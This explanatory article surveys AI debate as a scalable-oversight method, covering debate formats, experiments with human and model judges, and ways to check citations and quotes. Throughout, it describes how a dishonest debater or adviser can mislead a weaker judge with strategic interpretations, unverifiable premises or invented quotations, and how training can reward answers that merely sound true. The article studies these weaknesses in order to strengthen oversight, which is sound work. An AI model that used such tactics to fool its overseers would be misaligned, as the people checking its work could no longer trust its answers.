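# AI debate as a method of oversight: how a judge should weigh cited evidence against constructed arguments

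## What AI debate is, and the two kinds of support a debater can offer

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems in which two systems argue opposing sides of a question. A judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides between them. Developers can use the verdict to reward the systems in training, and users can take it as a reason to trust or reject an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It has become one of the main lines of work on scalable oversight, methods that let a weaker overseer supervise an AI system whose work the overseer cannot fully evaluate alone.

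Such methods are needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters can't, training rewards answers for sounding true. A model can then learn to give answers that sound true but aren't.

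*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to present practice. An AI agent carries out a research project in the quantitative social sciences and submits a paper with its code. It made many choices that nobody specified. For example, it may have computed statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then written up the most surprising one, which would make the finding nearly worthless. Even an expert would struggle to judge the whole output directly, yet somebody has to decide whether to reward the agent for it.

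*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes finding a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy from finding a check that catches the model's false statements during use. Debate could serve either purpose. If a judge wrongly accepts an answer during use, the result is one bad answer, but the same mistake in training teaches the model that bad answers are rewarded.

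### The game proposed in 2018

In the game that Irving and colleagues set out, both debaters see a question and state their answers, then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads everything and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater gains exactly what the other loses. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a graded reward. If the judge ends up 75% confident in debater A's answer, A receives a small positive reward and B a small negative one.

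Their illustration is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. At no point does anyone list all the merits of both places. Each debater attacks the weakest point in what the other has just said, so the exchange follows a single line of argument down to something the judge can settle, and it can stay short even where the full case for the answer would be enormous. (A result from complexity theory gives this idea a precise form for ideal debaters.)

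All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' openly stated bet that, in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If they are right, a debater who wants to win does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues treat whether the claim holds in any given setting as an empirical question.

Language models in 2018 could not yet hold a serious argument, so the first test used pictures. Irving and colleagues took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and trained an image classifier to act as judge. They gave it only six pixels of each digit, or four in a second version, chosen at random from the inked pixels. It identified the right digit 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

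Two debaters, both search algorithms with access to the entire image, then chose the pixels. At the start, one announced the true digit and the other a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time to support their digits. After the last pixel, the judge picked whichever announced digit better fitted the visible pixels. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

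A good part of that rise came from making the liar commit to its lie in advance. In a version without that commitment, the judge chose among all ten digits, as it had with random pixels, and the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit. The honest debater then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. These results are more comparable to the starting figures, and they are still 15 and 11.5 percentage points higher.

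The digit game is the simplest case of evidence that a judge can rely on. Neither debater could forge a pixel, so the judge could accept each revealed pixel as a fact about the image without trusting the debater who revealed it. Irving and colleagues treat such evidence as a condition of the whole method, because two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin.

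True pixels could still mislead the judge, however. The liar succeeded mostly by passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater couldn't show the judge the empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

Debaters today are language models that argue in prose. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) traces the work that followed the experiment: a body of theory, a series of experiments on judges, with mixed results, and the first attempts to train models through debate.

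### Formats that share the name

Researchers have changed the 2018 rules in several ways, and it matters which version produced a given result.

Most experiments use **assigned-side debate**, in which the experimenter picks a question with a known answer and tells one debater to defend the right answer and the other to defend a wrong one. In Carro and colleagues' fairly typical setup, two copies of the same model each write three turns of at most 100 words. They write at the same time because earlier work had found that judges could favour whoever spoke second. Assigning sides guarantees a disagreement and makes it easy to compute judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct side. But it also forces half of the debaters to defend something false, whereas the original proposal let debaters choose their own answers, and even choose the same one.

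Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, gave one debater back the choice of answer in what they call open debate. That debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway, and its opponent gets the other answer. **Proposer-critic debate**, which Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested on programming and logic problems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gives both debaters a choice. The proposer writes a solution and argues for it. The critic decides whether to agree or disagree, and explains why. The judge then rules only on whether the proposer's solution is correct. Since the critic may agree, both can win or both can lose, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

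The usual comparison for all of these is **consultancy**, in which one adviser argues for one answer, the judge may ask questions, and nobody argues the other side. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a worst-case stand-in for RLHF, with one human relying on one expert of unknown reliability and no second opinion. Their adviser had to defend the wrong answer half of the time. This requirement lowers the judge's accuracy, and Kenton and colleagues concede that it probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. In an open version, the adviser picks the answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in the judge's position, so consultancy describes a good deal of ordinary use.

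A separate literature uses "debate" to mean a way of getting a better answer from a group of models. The models, often copies of one model, answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own, and then settle on an answer by agreement or majority vote. Elasky and colleagues distinguish this from judge-mediated debate. The difference matters in practice because copies of one model can share an error and agree on it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method between the two, in which models work together to resolve their disagreement and a weaker judge verifies their consensus. From here on, "debate" means an exchange before a judge who has to decide.

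### Cited evidence and constructed argument

A debater who argues in prose can do more than uncover pixels. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, people debated questions about a short story that the judge had not read. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted the quotes, so the judge knew they were exact. The rest of the turn was the debater's own prose, which the judge could assess only by deciding whether it made sense.

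The highlighted passages are **cited evidence**, which is material from outside the debate that the judge can look up, such as a passage, a dataset or a record. The rest of the turn is mostly **constructed argument**, which is reasoning the debater produces itself, such as a derivation, an inference, a causal account, or a new reading of the other side's source.

Some debates add a mechanical check on quotations. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave debaters a tool that compared each quotation with the source text and marked it as verified or unverified. They told the judge to trust only the verified ones. A **verified quote** consists of words that a check outside the debaters' control has found in the source. The check does not show that the words are true or relevant to the question, and it does not control how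 the judge interprets them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a judge can verify exactly the right statement and still accept an interpretation that a debater picked for strategic reasons.

Cited evidence and constructed arguments can each be easy or hard for a judge to check. If a debater cites a company's unpublished field data, or a report that no library holds, the judge has only the debater's word until somebody produces the source. A debater may also do a calculation that appears in no source but that the judge can rerun in a minute. Bowman's instructions to debaters reflect this. He asks them to back their factual claims with evidence, and his examples are links to scientific papers and code that the judge can run, which may well be code the debater wrote.

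| | The judge can check it | The judge cannot check it |
|---|---|---|
| The debater points to a source | A passage in a report that the judge can open | A figure from data that nobody has released |
| The debater builds the support itself | A calculation that the judge can rerun | A causal story that no available record would confirm or refute |

Real arguments tend to mix cited evidence with reasoning. Li and colleagues imagine an agent defending a statistical assumption by saying that most of the correct papers in the field support it. The agent cites each paper, and the judge can read any of them. But the claim that a majority of papers is the right test for the assumption is reasoning, and the judge can't settle it by reading the papers.

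The possibility of a check can also support a claim, even if nobody carries the check out. Irving and colleagues built a game for people in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it in ordinary language before a judge who cannot see it. Each debater may reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Her reply is pure inference, since nobody has revealed a pixel yet. But it makes a prediction about particular pixels, and Bob could use his one reveal to expose the prediction if it were false. If he doesn't, the judge has some reason to believe her. In informal play, Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, although they ran no formal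 trial.

### A dispute about fertiliser

This invented example includes both kinds of support. A farm trial compares plots that received a new fertiliser with plots that did not. The judge must decide whether the fertiliser raised yields in the trial. Debater A argues that it did, and Debater B argues that it did not.

A quotes the trial report's finding that the treated plots yielded 12% more than the untreated ones. The quote tool confirms that these words are in the report, so A has a verified quote. B accepts the quote and points to a table in the same report showing that only the treated plots were irrigated. B also claims, without a source, that irrigation alone raises yields by about 10%.

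The report gives a difference between two groups of plots, and A's argument depends on the fertiliser having caused it. The quote tool has confirmed the report's words about the difference. The causal step is easy to miss, and it is A's own construction even if A never states it.

B's reply has three parts, which differ in how well a judge can check them. The table is cited evidence, and a judge who has the report can look it up. B then uses the table to reinterpret A's source, arguing that the treated plots differed from the others in two ways, so the 12% is the combined effect of fertiliser and water. This is a constructed argument, but a judge who knows nothing about farming can follow it and check each step against the report. The 10% figure is a factual premise supported only by B's word. It would become cited evidence if B produced an irrigation trial that supported it.

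If the yield of an untreated plot is set at 100, a treated plot yields 112. If water alone would have raised the yield to 110, the fertiliser added 2, or a little under 2% of the irrigated plot's yield. If water alone would have raised it only to 103, the fertiliser added 9. The judge can confirm that both subtractions are correct, but the fertiliser's effect depends on the yield from water alone, and B has offered no source for that number.

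## Deciding whether a debate will help the judge

In the fertiliser dispute, Debater B helped most by pointing to the irrigation table. A judge who had never opened the trial report would learn a lot from that, but one who had already spotted the table would learn very little. Debate also takes more computation and more of the judge's time than a single answer. So before running one, it makes sense to ask what this judge lacks and whether two opposed debaters are likely to supply it.

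Researchers have tested debate on judges with quite different limitations. In some experiments, the judge could not see the text that the question was about. In others, the judge could see everything but reasoned less well than the debaters or already held firm opinions.

### Judges who cannot see the text

The earliest experiments with arguments in prose found no benefit. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used multiple-choice questions about long texts. People who knew a text wrote convincing arguments for the correct answer and for a wrong one. Judges who had not read the whole text then chose between the answers, and the arguments did not make their choices more accurate. Neither side could reply to the other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish,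 Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. Judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

Michael and colleagues got a better result the following year, with skilled debaters and a looser format. Most of their participants came from New York University's debate team. The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of reading questions about long texts, and the researchers kept only those that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that every reader with unlimited time got right. The judge could question both sides, though each extra round carried a small penalty. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The researchers estimated that the best achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key.

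Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 argued instead of people. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and it often repeated passages it had already used.

Khan and colleagues then found that debate between models helped judges on the same kind of question. Their debaters, mostly versions of GPT-4-Turbo in the main tests, drafted 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the one most likely to persuade. Human judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, and model judges 48%. Both did much better after a debate. Judges also became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. If that pattern holds for stronger systems, it is a good reason to prefer debate for supervising them.

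Choosing the best of 16 drafts only approximates training. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, by having it debate copies of itself. The training favoured speeches that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side, whether or not that side was correct. Even so, judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved. Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such rise.

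| Experiment | Who argued | Who judged | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | A language model | 76% | 54% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, trained | GPT-4-Turbo, trained to judge | 77% | 68% |

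### How much of the gain comes from delivering evidence

None of these judges had the text, so anything that showed them the right passage would have helped, and debate may have worked mainly by doing this.

Khan and colleagues tested three versions of debate, in which debaters could only quote the story, only argue, or do both. GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately with quotes alone and least accurately with arguments alone, because a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily without quotes. Adding arguments to the quotes made the verdicts worse, since it gave that debater more room to persuade. Khan and colleagues still included arguments in their main experiments because that format is more natural for human readers and closer to how people use language models.

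Arnesen and colleagues separated the effects in another way, by testing two setups that lie between consultancy and debate. Accuracy with ordinary consultancy was 68%. In "ensembled" consultancy, the judge considers a case for each answer separately and the experimenters average the two verdicts, which raised accuracy to 72%. In "double" consultancy, the judge reads both cases side by side, but neither adviser has seen the other's, and accuracy was 75%. In debate, where the two sides can also answer each other, it was 77%.

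Debate's lead over consultancy was nine points. Four came from hearing a case for each answer and three from comparing the cases directly, which leaves two for the debaters' replies to each other. Even those two may not come from the replies. The debate models had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not, and Arnesen and colleagues suspect this explains some of the difference. They also found the judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody can reply, as after two-turn debates.

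More quotation does not necessarily help the judge. In the human experiment by Michael and colleagues, consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% on average, against 3.5%), but judges did worse with consultants. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent would have had a strong incentive to quote that evidence.

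Michael and colleagues also suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent had the chance to refute it and didn't. That would be a benefit of argument that counting quotations would not measure. But together, these experiments suggest that an opponent helped mostly by supplying the passage that the other side left out. The opponent has to reason to choose that passage, even if the judge never reads the reasoning.

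This also limits how far the results carry over. Stories are short, and debaters can quote them exactly. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotes, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a version of the story in which that answer is right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

### Judges who have the material but lack the ability

A person supervising a highly capable AI system may have all the relevant documents and still not understand the physics in them. Kenton and colleagues therefore ran debates on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In five others, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the debaters and the judge had the same information. The ninth used questions with images that everyone could see. The debaters were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges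 ranged from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

The earlier results held up on the tasks with a hidden article. For every judge except Gemma, debate beat both consultancy and answering without the article. But every judge did best when given the article, so a debate about what a source contains is a poor substitute when the judge can read the source.

The gain nearly disappeared when there was no article to hide. Debate still beat consultancy, but a judge who already has all the information can also answer the question alone. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after debate than alone, the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was too small to distinguish from chance, and Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Kenton and colleagues think GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging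 copies of itself, was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate had a small benefit or none.

They also read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had given the wrong verdict. The judge had made a logical error of its own in 11 of them, and poor debating explained only one. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge had not used this.

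A test on sabotaged research code likewise found no benefit from debate.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied when a judge can use an objection. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to infer a rule from coloured grids. They compared proposer-critic debates, in which both debaters were copies of a stronger model, with open consultancy, which had the same proposer but no critic. The judge could see the problem and the proposed answer.

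They scored the verdicts with **macro-F1**, because a judge who accepts everything can still have high accuracy. If 70 of 100 answers are right, a judge who accepts all 100 is 70% accurate but catches none of the wrong answers. Macro-F1 is the plain average of two F1 scores, one for wrong answers and one for right answers. The score for wrong answers is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected and the share of the judge's rejections that were correct, so it is low if either share is low. The score for right answers is calculated the same way, using acceptances instead of rejections.

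The judge who accepts everything has an F1 score of 0.82 on the right answers and 0 on the wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.41. A second judge, who accepts 56 of the right answers and rejects 14 of the wrong ones, is also 70% accurate but has F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.48, for a macro-F1 of 0.64.

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. In three of them, debate raised macro-F1 over consultancy by 7 to 16 points (0.07 to 0.16 on the scale above). The low end comes from one pairing whose gain fell from 14 points to 7 when the judge had a simpler prompt. In the other two pairings, debate made no difference. Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right answers that they rejected hardly changed. This is the more valuable kind of improvement for training, where accepting a wrong answer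 does lasting harm.

Debate helped in only three of the five pairings, those in which the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. The difference could not be explained by checking an answer being easier than producing it, because the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings.

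In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was about as good as the judge, so it had little to add. The judges also checked less for themselves. In the formats without a critic, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, acting as judge, did its own verification in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, that fell to 16% to 31%, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection as if it were testimony. In the three pairings that gained, judges verified at least 78% of the time in every format.

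*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes an example of each outcome. In the first, the task was to build a tree, a branching structure of linked points, or nodes, with a given number of nodes *n*. Each node heads a subtree made up of itself and everything below it, and the sizes of all the subtrees had to add up to a given total *s*. The proposer's program rejected a request as impossible only if *s* was smaller than *n*.

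Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs, found that they worked, and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when one node is at the top and all the others are directly below it. The top node's subtree then contains all *n* nodes, and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees contains one. For three nodes, the minimum is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so a total of 3 is impossible, yet the program's check would let it through. The judge rederived the bound, traced this input and rejected the program.

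The critic in the second example was also right. It said that a program failed when its input was zero, an objection that was short and easy to test. The judge drew up a table of checks, and in the row for zero it cited a special case in the code that handled this input, but the code contained no such case. The judge then rejected the objection with high confidence.

Both of these objections were constructed arguments, and no quotation from a source could have replaced them. Argument helped the judge more here than in the reading experiments because it gave the judge a specific calculation to run.

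The debaters' later speeches added nothing measurable. In the three pairings that gained, judges who saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who also read the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues also found that extra rounds did not make model judges more accurate. Later rounds may matter more in human debates. Michael and colleagues found that in 25% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could expose the other's mistakes. These results don't settle whether rebuttals are useful in training, where debaters could learn to use them better.

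Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, and they present their condition as a hypothesis that fits their own experiments. The three pairings that gained were also the most capable. In the other two, both parts of the condition failed together, so the data don't show what happens when a careful judge hears a critic with nothing to add, or when a good critic faces a judge who doesn't check. General capability might explain both parts of the condition. They also chose tasks whose answers a program can verify, and they do not claim that the result carries over to research plans or essays.

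### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges' existing beliefs may also interfere with their judgment. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 121 factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease, and half were sceptical of those views. Each judge marked a claim as true or false, went through three rounds with one or two AI advisers, and then answered again. The advisers were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o and cited sources.

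The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each format. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. After the session, mainstream judges were about 15 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. For sceptical judges the advantage was only 4.7 points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). If the two formats were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five.

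Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy, in which a lone adviser addresses the judge, lowered it by about 7 points among mainstream judges and raised it by 5 among sceptical ones. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. For these judges, much of debate's value was that it talked fewer of them out of correct beliefs.

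### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

Much of the evidence for debate comes from experiments in which it outperformed consultancy, and in most of these the consultant had to defend a false answer half of the time. This rule imitates a worst case, and it also let Michael and colleagues start debate and consultancy from the same even odds between the two answers. But an adviser that is free to choose its answer will often be right more than half of the time, which changes the comparison.

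The session counts published by Rahman and colleagues can be used to estimate how judges' accuracy depends on how often the consultant defends the truth. Across all subgroups, judges gave the right verdict in about 84% of sessions in which the consultant defended the truth and about 37% of those in which it defended a falsehood. There were roughly equal numbers of each, so judges were right in 60% of sessions overall. If the consultant instead chose its own side and was right 70% of the time, and the two rates stayed the same, judges would be right in 0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 37%, or about 70% of cases, the same accuracy they reached with debate. If the consultant was right 90% of the time, judges would be right in 79% of cases.

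This is only a rough calculation. An adviser that believes a wrong answer might defend it more convincingly than one told to defend it, and judges would probably trust an adviser more if they knew it was usually right. But the calculation does show that debate's ten-point lead in that experiment depends heavily on how often the adviser lies.

Kenton and colleagues examined the same issue with the open versions of both formats. On average, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate on the hidden-article tasks, and about equally accurate with both on the others. But judges did much better with debate when the stronger model had picked the wrong answer, and slightly better with consultancy when it had picked the right one.

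Consultancy can therefore look good on average when the adviser is accurate, even if the judge accepts nearly all of the adviser's mistakes. Average accuracy may matter most to someone who wants good answers today from a fairly reliable system. The mistakes matter more to someone who is training a model or checking for deception, and debate has a better record of catching them.

Making an adviser lie doesn't always weaken consultancy, either. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 was so bad at defending wrong answers that judges were right more often when it was lying (87%) than when it was telling the truth (74%). Results also depend on the judge. Arnesen and colleagues found that an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half of the time. They note that the judge used by Khan and colleagues agreed with the strongest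 consultants more than 90% of the time. Debate's 22-point lead over consultancy with model judges in that study is probably due in part to the judge being too easy to persuade.

The traditional comparison is still useful as a stress test, since it indicates how badly a judge could do with an untrustworthy adviser, but it doesn't show that debate is worth using. For that, debate has to beat both the judge working alone and an adviser that picks its own side. It should also beat two advisers who never reply to each other, because they come close to debate's accuracy and are simpler to run.

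### Cooperation, and wider gaps in ability

If the models are trying to be helpful, making them opponents may be a mistake. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* proposes a method in which two models that have given different answers look for the "crux", the premise or step on which their disagreement turns. After each exchange, either model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. If they agree, the judge verifies the result; if not, the judge decides a narrower question. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate, in which neither side could concede.

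This is a large difference, and it fits other evidence that weak judges struggle to settle disputes between two stronger models. But the method assumes that the models follow instructions and reason reliably. Its theoretical analysis also assumes that the judge almost always accepts an answer the models agree on, so if they agree on a wrong answer, the judge will nearly always be wrong too. The gain therefore comes largely from relying less on the judge. That makes sense when the models are trustworthy and the question is hard, but it gives little protection if one of them is trying to deceive, although standard debate is about as vulnerable in that case, according to the proposal.

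No method tested so far seems to cope well as the difference in ability grows. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compared four oversight games, including debate, using Elo skill ratings like those in chess. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate of the four for a given difference in rating, but success became rarer in every game as the supervised system grew stronger. A good result with today's debaters may therefore not hold when a stronger model replaces them, so the test is worth repeating.

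### Questions to answer before choosing debate

A team considering a debate can answer most of the questions below with a modest set of past cases whose correct answers are known. Suppose the team has 100 such cases, of which a model answered 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly.

1. Can the judge simply read the source? If the judge lacks only a document that is short enough to read, hand it over. Debate makes more sense when the document is too long, or when the judge has read it and still can't decide.

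2. How well does the judge do alone? In the example, the judge accepts 54 of the 60 right answers and rejects only 12 of the 40 wrong ones. That gives a macro-F1 of 0.59 and leaves plenty of room for improvement. If the judge already caught 38 of the 40, there would be little reason to go on.

3. Is the critic better than the judge? Ask the critic to mark the same answers without any debate. If it also accepts 54 of the right answers but rejects 30 of the wrong ones, its macro-F1 is 0.83, and it has something to offer. If it rejects 13, a debate would mostly add words.

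4. Does the judge use what the critic provides? Run some trial debates on the same cases. If the judge now rejects close to 30 of the wrong answers, the critic's knowledge is getting through. If it still rejects about 12, read the transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's objections or only restates them. More rounds are unlikely to fix that.

5. Would something cheaper do as well? Compare the full debate with a single critique, and with two separate cases for the two answers. In most of the experiments with model judges, these recovered nearly all of the benefit.

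6. Which mistake is worse? Debate has mainly helped judges to reject wrong answers, sometimes at the price of rejecting a few more right ones. This is usually a good trade in training. It may be a bad one if every rejected answer means a week of repeated work.

7. How far can anyone trust the models? If there is good reason to think they are honest, letting them resolve their disagreement may work better than making them argue. If not, the trial debates should include some in which a debater has instructions to defend a wrong answer as persuasively as it can.

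## Checking that a citation says what the debater claims

When a debater cites a source, the judge can start by checking whether the source supports the claim, which is usually much easier than deciding whether the claim is true. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) applied this idea in *WebGPT*, training versions of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and reading pages through typed commands. One command saved a passage as a reference, but only if the words appeared on the open page. People who compared the answers could then read the saved passages instead of researching each subject themselves.

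*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a model that quotes evidence for its answers and declines to answer when it is unsure. Irving, who had proposed debate four years earlier, co-wrote the paper. Human evaluators judged its responses high-quality for 80% of one set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for longer explanations.

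A source can also back a false claim. When Nakano and colleagues asked WebGPT whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. They use this answer to show that the model sometimes quotes highly unreliable sources. Their training method rewards a model for picking references that raters find convincing, even if those references don't represent the evidence fairly. They suggest debate as one remedy for this. They also worry that citations make an answer look more authoritative than it is.

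A citation in a debate has to pass several separate checks. It makes sense to start with the easiest, because a citation that fails one check needs no further checking.

| Check | Who or what can do it | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist, and can the judge open it? | A link checker or a library catalogue | Almost nothing | Treats a page behind a paywall as missing |
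| Are the quoted words in it? | A program that compares text | Almost nothing | Rejects a real quotation because of a copying slip |
| Does the surrounding text change their meaning? | The opponent, or a judge who reads the whole paragraph | A few minutes | Misses a qualification elsewhere in the document |
| Does the passage support the claim? | A person or a language model | Minutes for a person, seconds for a model | Accepts a claim that goes further than the passage |
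| Is the source itself sound? | Someone who traces where its information came from | Minutes to hours | Counts copies of one source as independent confirmation |

If a citation fails, the claim may still be true, but the judge has only the debater's word for it.

### Does the source exist?

Judges can't check a citation just by reading it. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, a 2026 audit of ten models, describes invented references as correctly formatted, appropriate to the context and nearly impossible to tell from real ones without looking them up.

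In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web links from ten models and research agents. They counted a link as hallucinated if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy from any date. Depending on the model, between 3% and 13% of links were hallucinated, and between 5% and 18% didn't work, including the hallucinated ones. A broken link to a real page would count as hallucinated if the page had never been archived, but Rao and colleagues think their figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

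Research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that ran a single search. Of the two agents, Google's hallucinated 13.3% of its links and OpenAI's 3.5%.

Rao and colleagues also released a short program that checks links. When three models used it to correct their own answers, the share of broken links fell from between 5% and 16% to under 1%, by the researchers' count. A smaller model did worse because it kept proposing links that the program had flagged. That is a reason to run the program outside the debaters' control.

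The program could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because the sites had paywalls or blocked automated visitors. When the researchers tried 600 of these links in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked. A judge should therefore check a link marked "unknown" rather than count it against the debater.

References to papers can be much less reliable than links. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4%, depending on the model. Across the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabricated and only 31.8% were correct in every bibliographic detail. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, but it answered only about half the time. The models mostly invented new references rather than repeating fake ones already in the literature, so a list of known fakes would catch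 few of them.

Newer models may also give a judge more fake references to catch. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) found that, without internet access, models from 2026 cited far more than their 2025 predecessors and gave more fake references per response. The paper conjectures that training with search tools taught these models to cite routinely, and that they keep doing so without the tools. A debate that requires citations should therefore give the debaters a search tool or a fixed set of documents.

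### Are the quoted words there?

The verified quotes described earlier come from debate experiments at Anthropic, reported in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023). Versions of Claude 2 argued about stories that the judge, also a language model, could not see. Debaters put each quotation between special tags, and a program changed the tags to show whether the quoted words appeared in the story. The judge was instructed to trust only verified quotes, not text in ordinary quotation marks.

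The search catches invented quotations and real ones that a debater has altered, for example by changing "may" to "will". The prospect of being checked may also affect what debaters write. Khan and colleagues, who used a similar tool, found that their strongest debaters quoted mostly verified text, while weaker ones were more likely to make quotations up. Of the 16 human judges in their study who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes when deciding.

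The program also rejects some honest quotations. Radhakrishnan describes the match as somewhat strict, and the program marked a quotation as unverified even if the debater had only made a harmless copying error. In one of his published debates, the question was whether a character named Dan had taken his companion to a time machine factory or to a prison. The debater arguing for the prison, which was the right answer, relied on a passage in which the pair's vehicle passes through a barred door. The program marked that passage as unverified but verified every quotation for the factory. A judge who followed the instructions would have had to ignore the best evidence for the right answer.

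Radhakrishnan doesn't explain why the match failed. Since the prison was the right answer, a copying slip seems more likely than an invention.

Khan and colleagues ignored capital letters and punctuation when matching quotations to the source, so a missing comma did not cause a rejection. But their program would still reject a quotation in which the debater had replaced a few words with an ellipsis. Ignoring punctuation can also hide a change in meaning, since "No, change was necessary" and "No change was necessary" are identical without the comma. It might be better to show the debater the closest passage in the source and allow one corrected quotation.

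A judge may still believe a quotation that is marked as unverified. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges sometimes did so despite their instructions.

### Does the surrounding text change the meaning?

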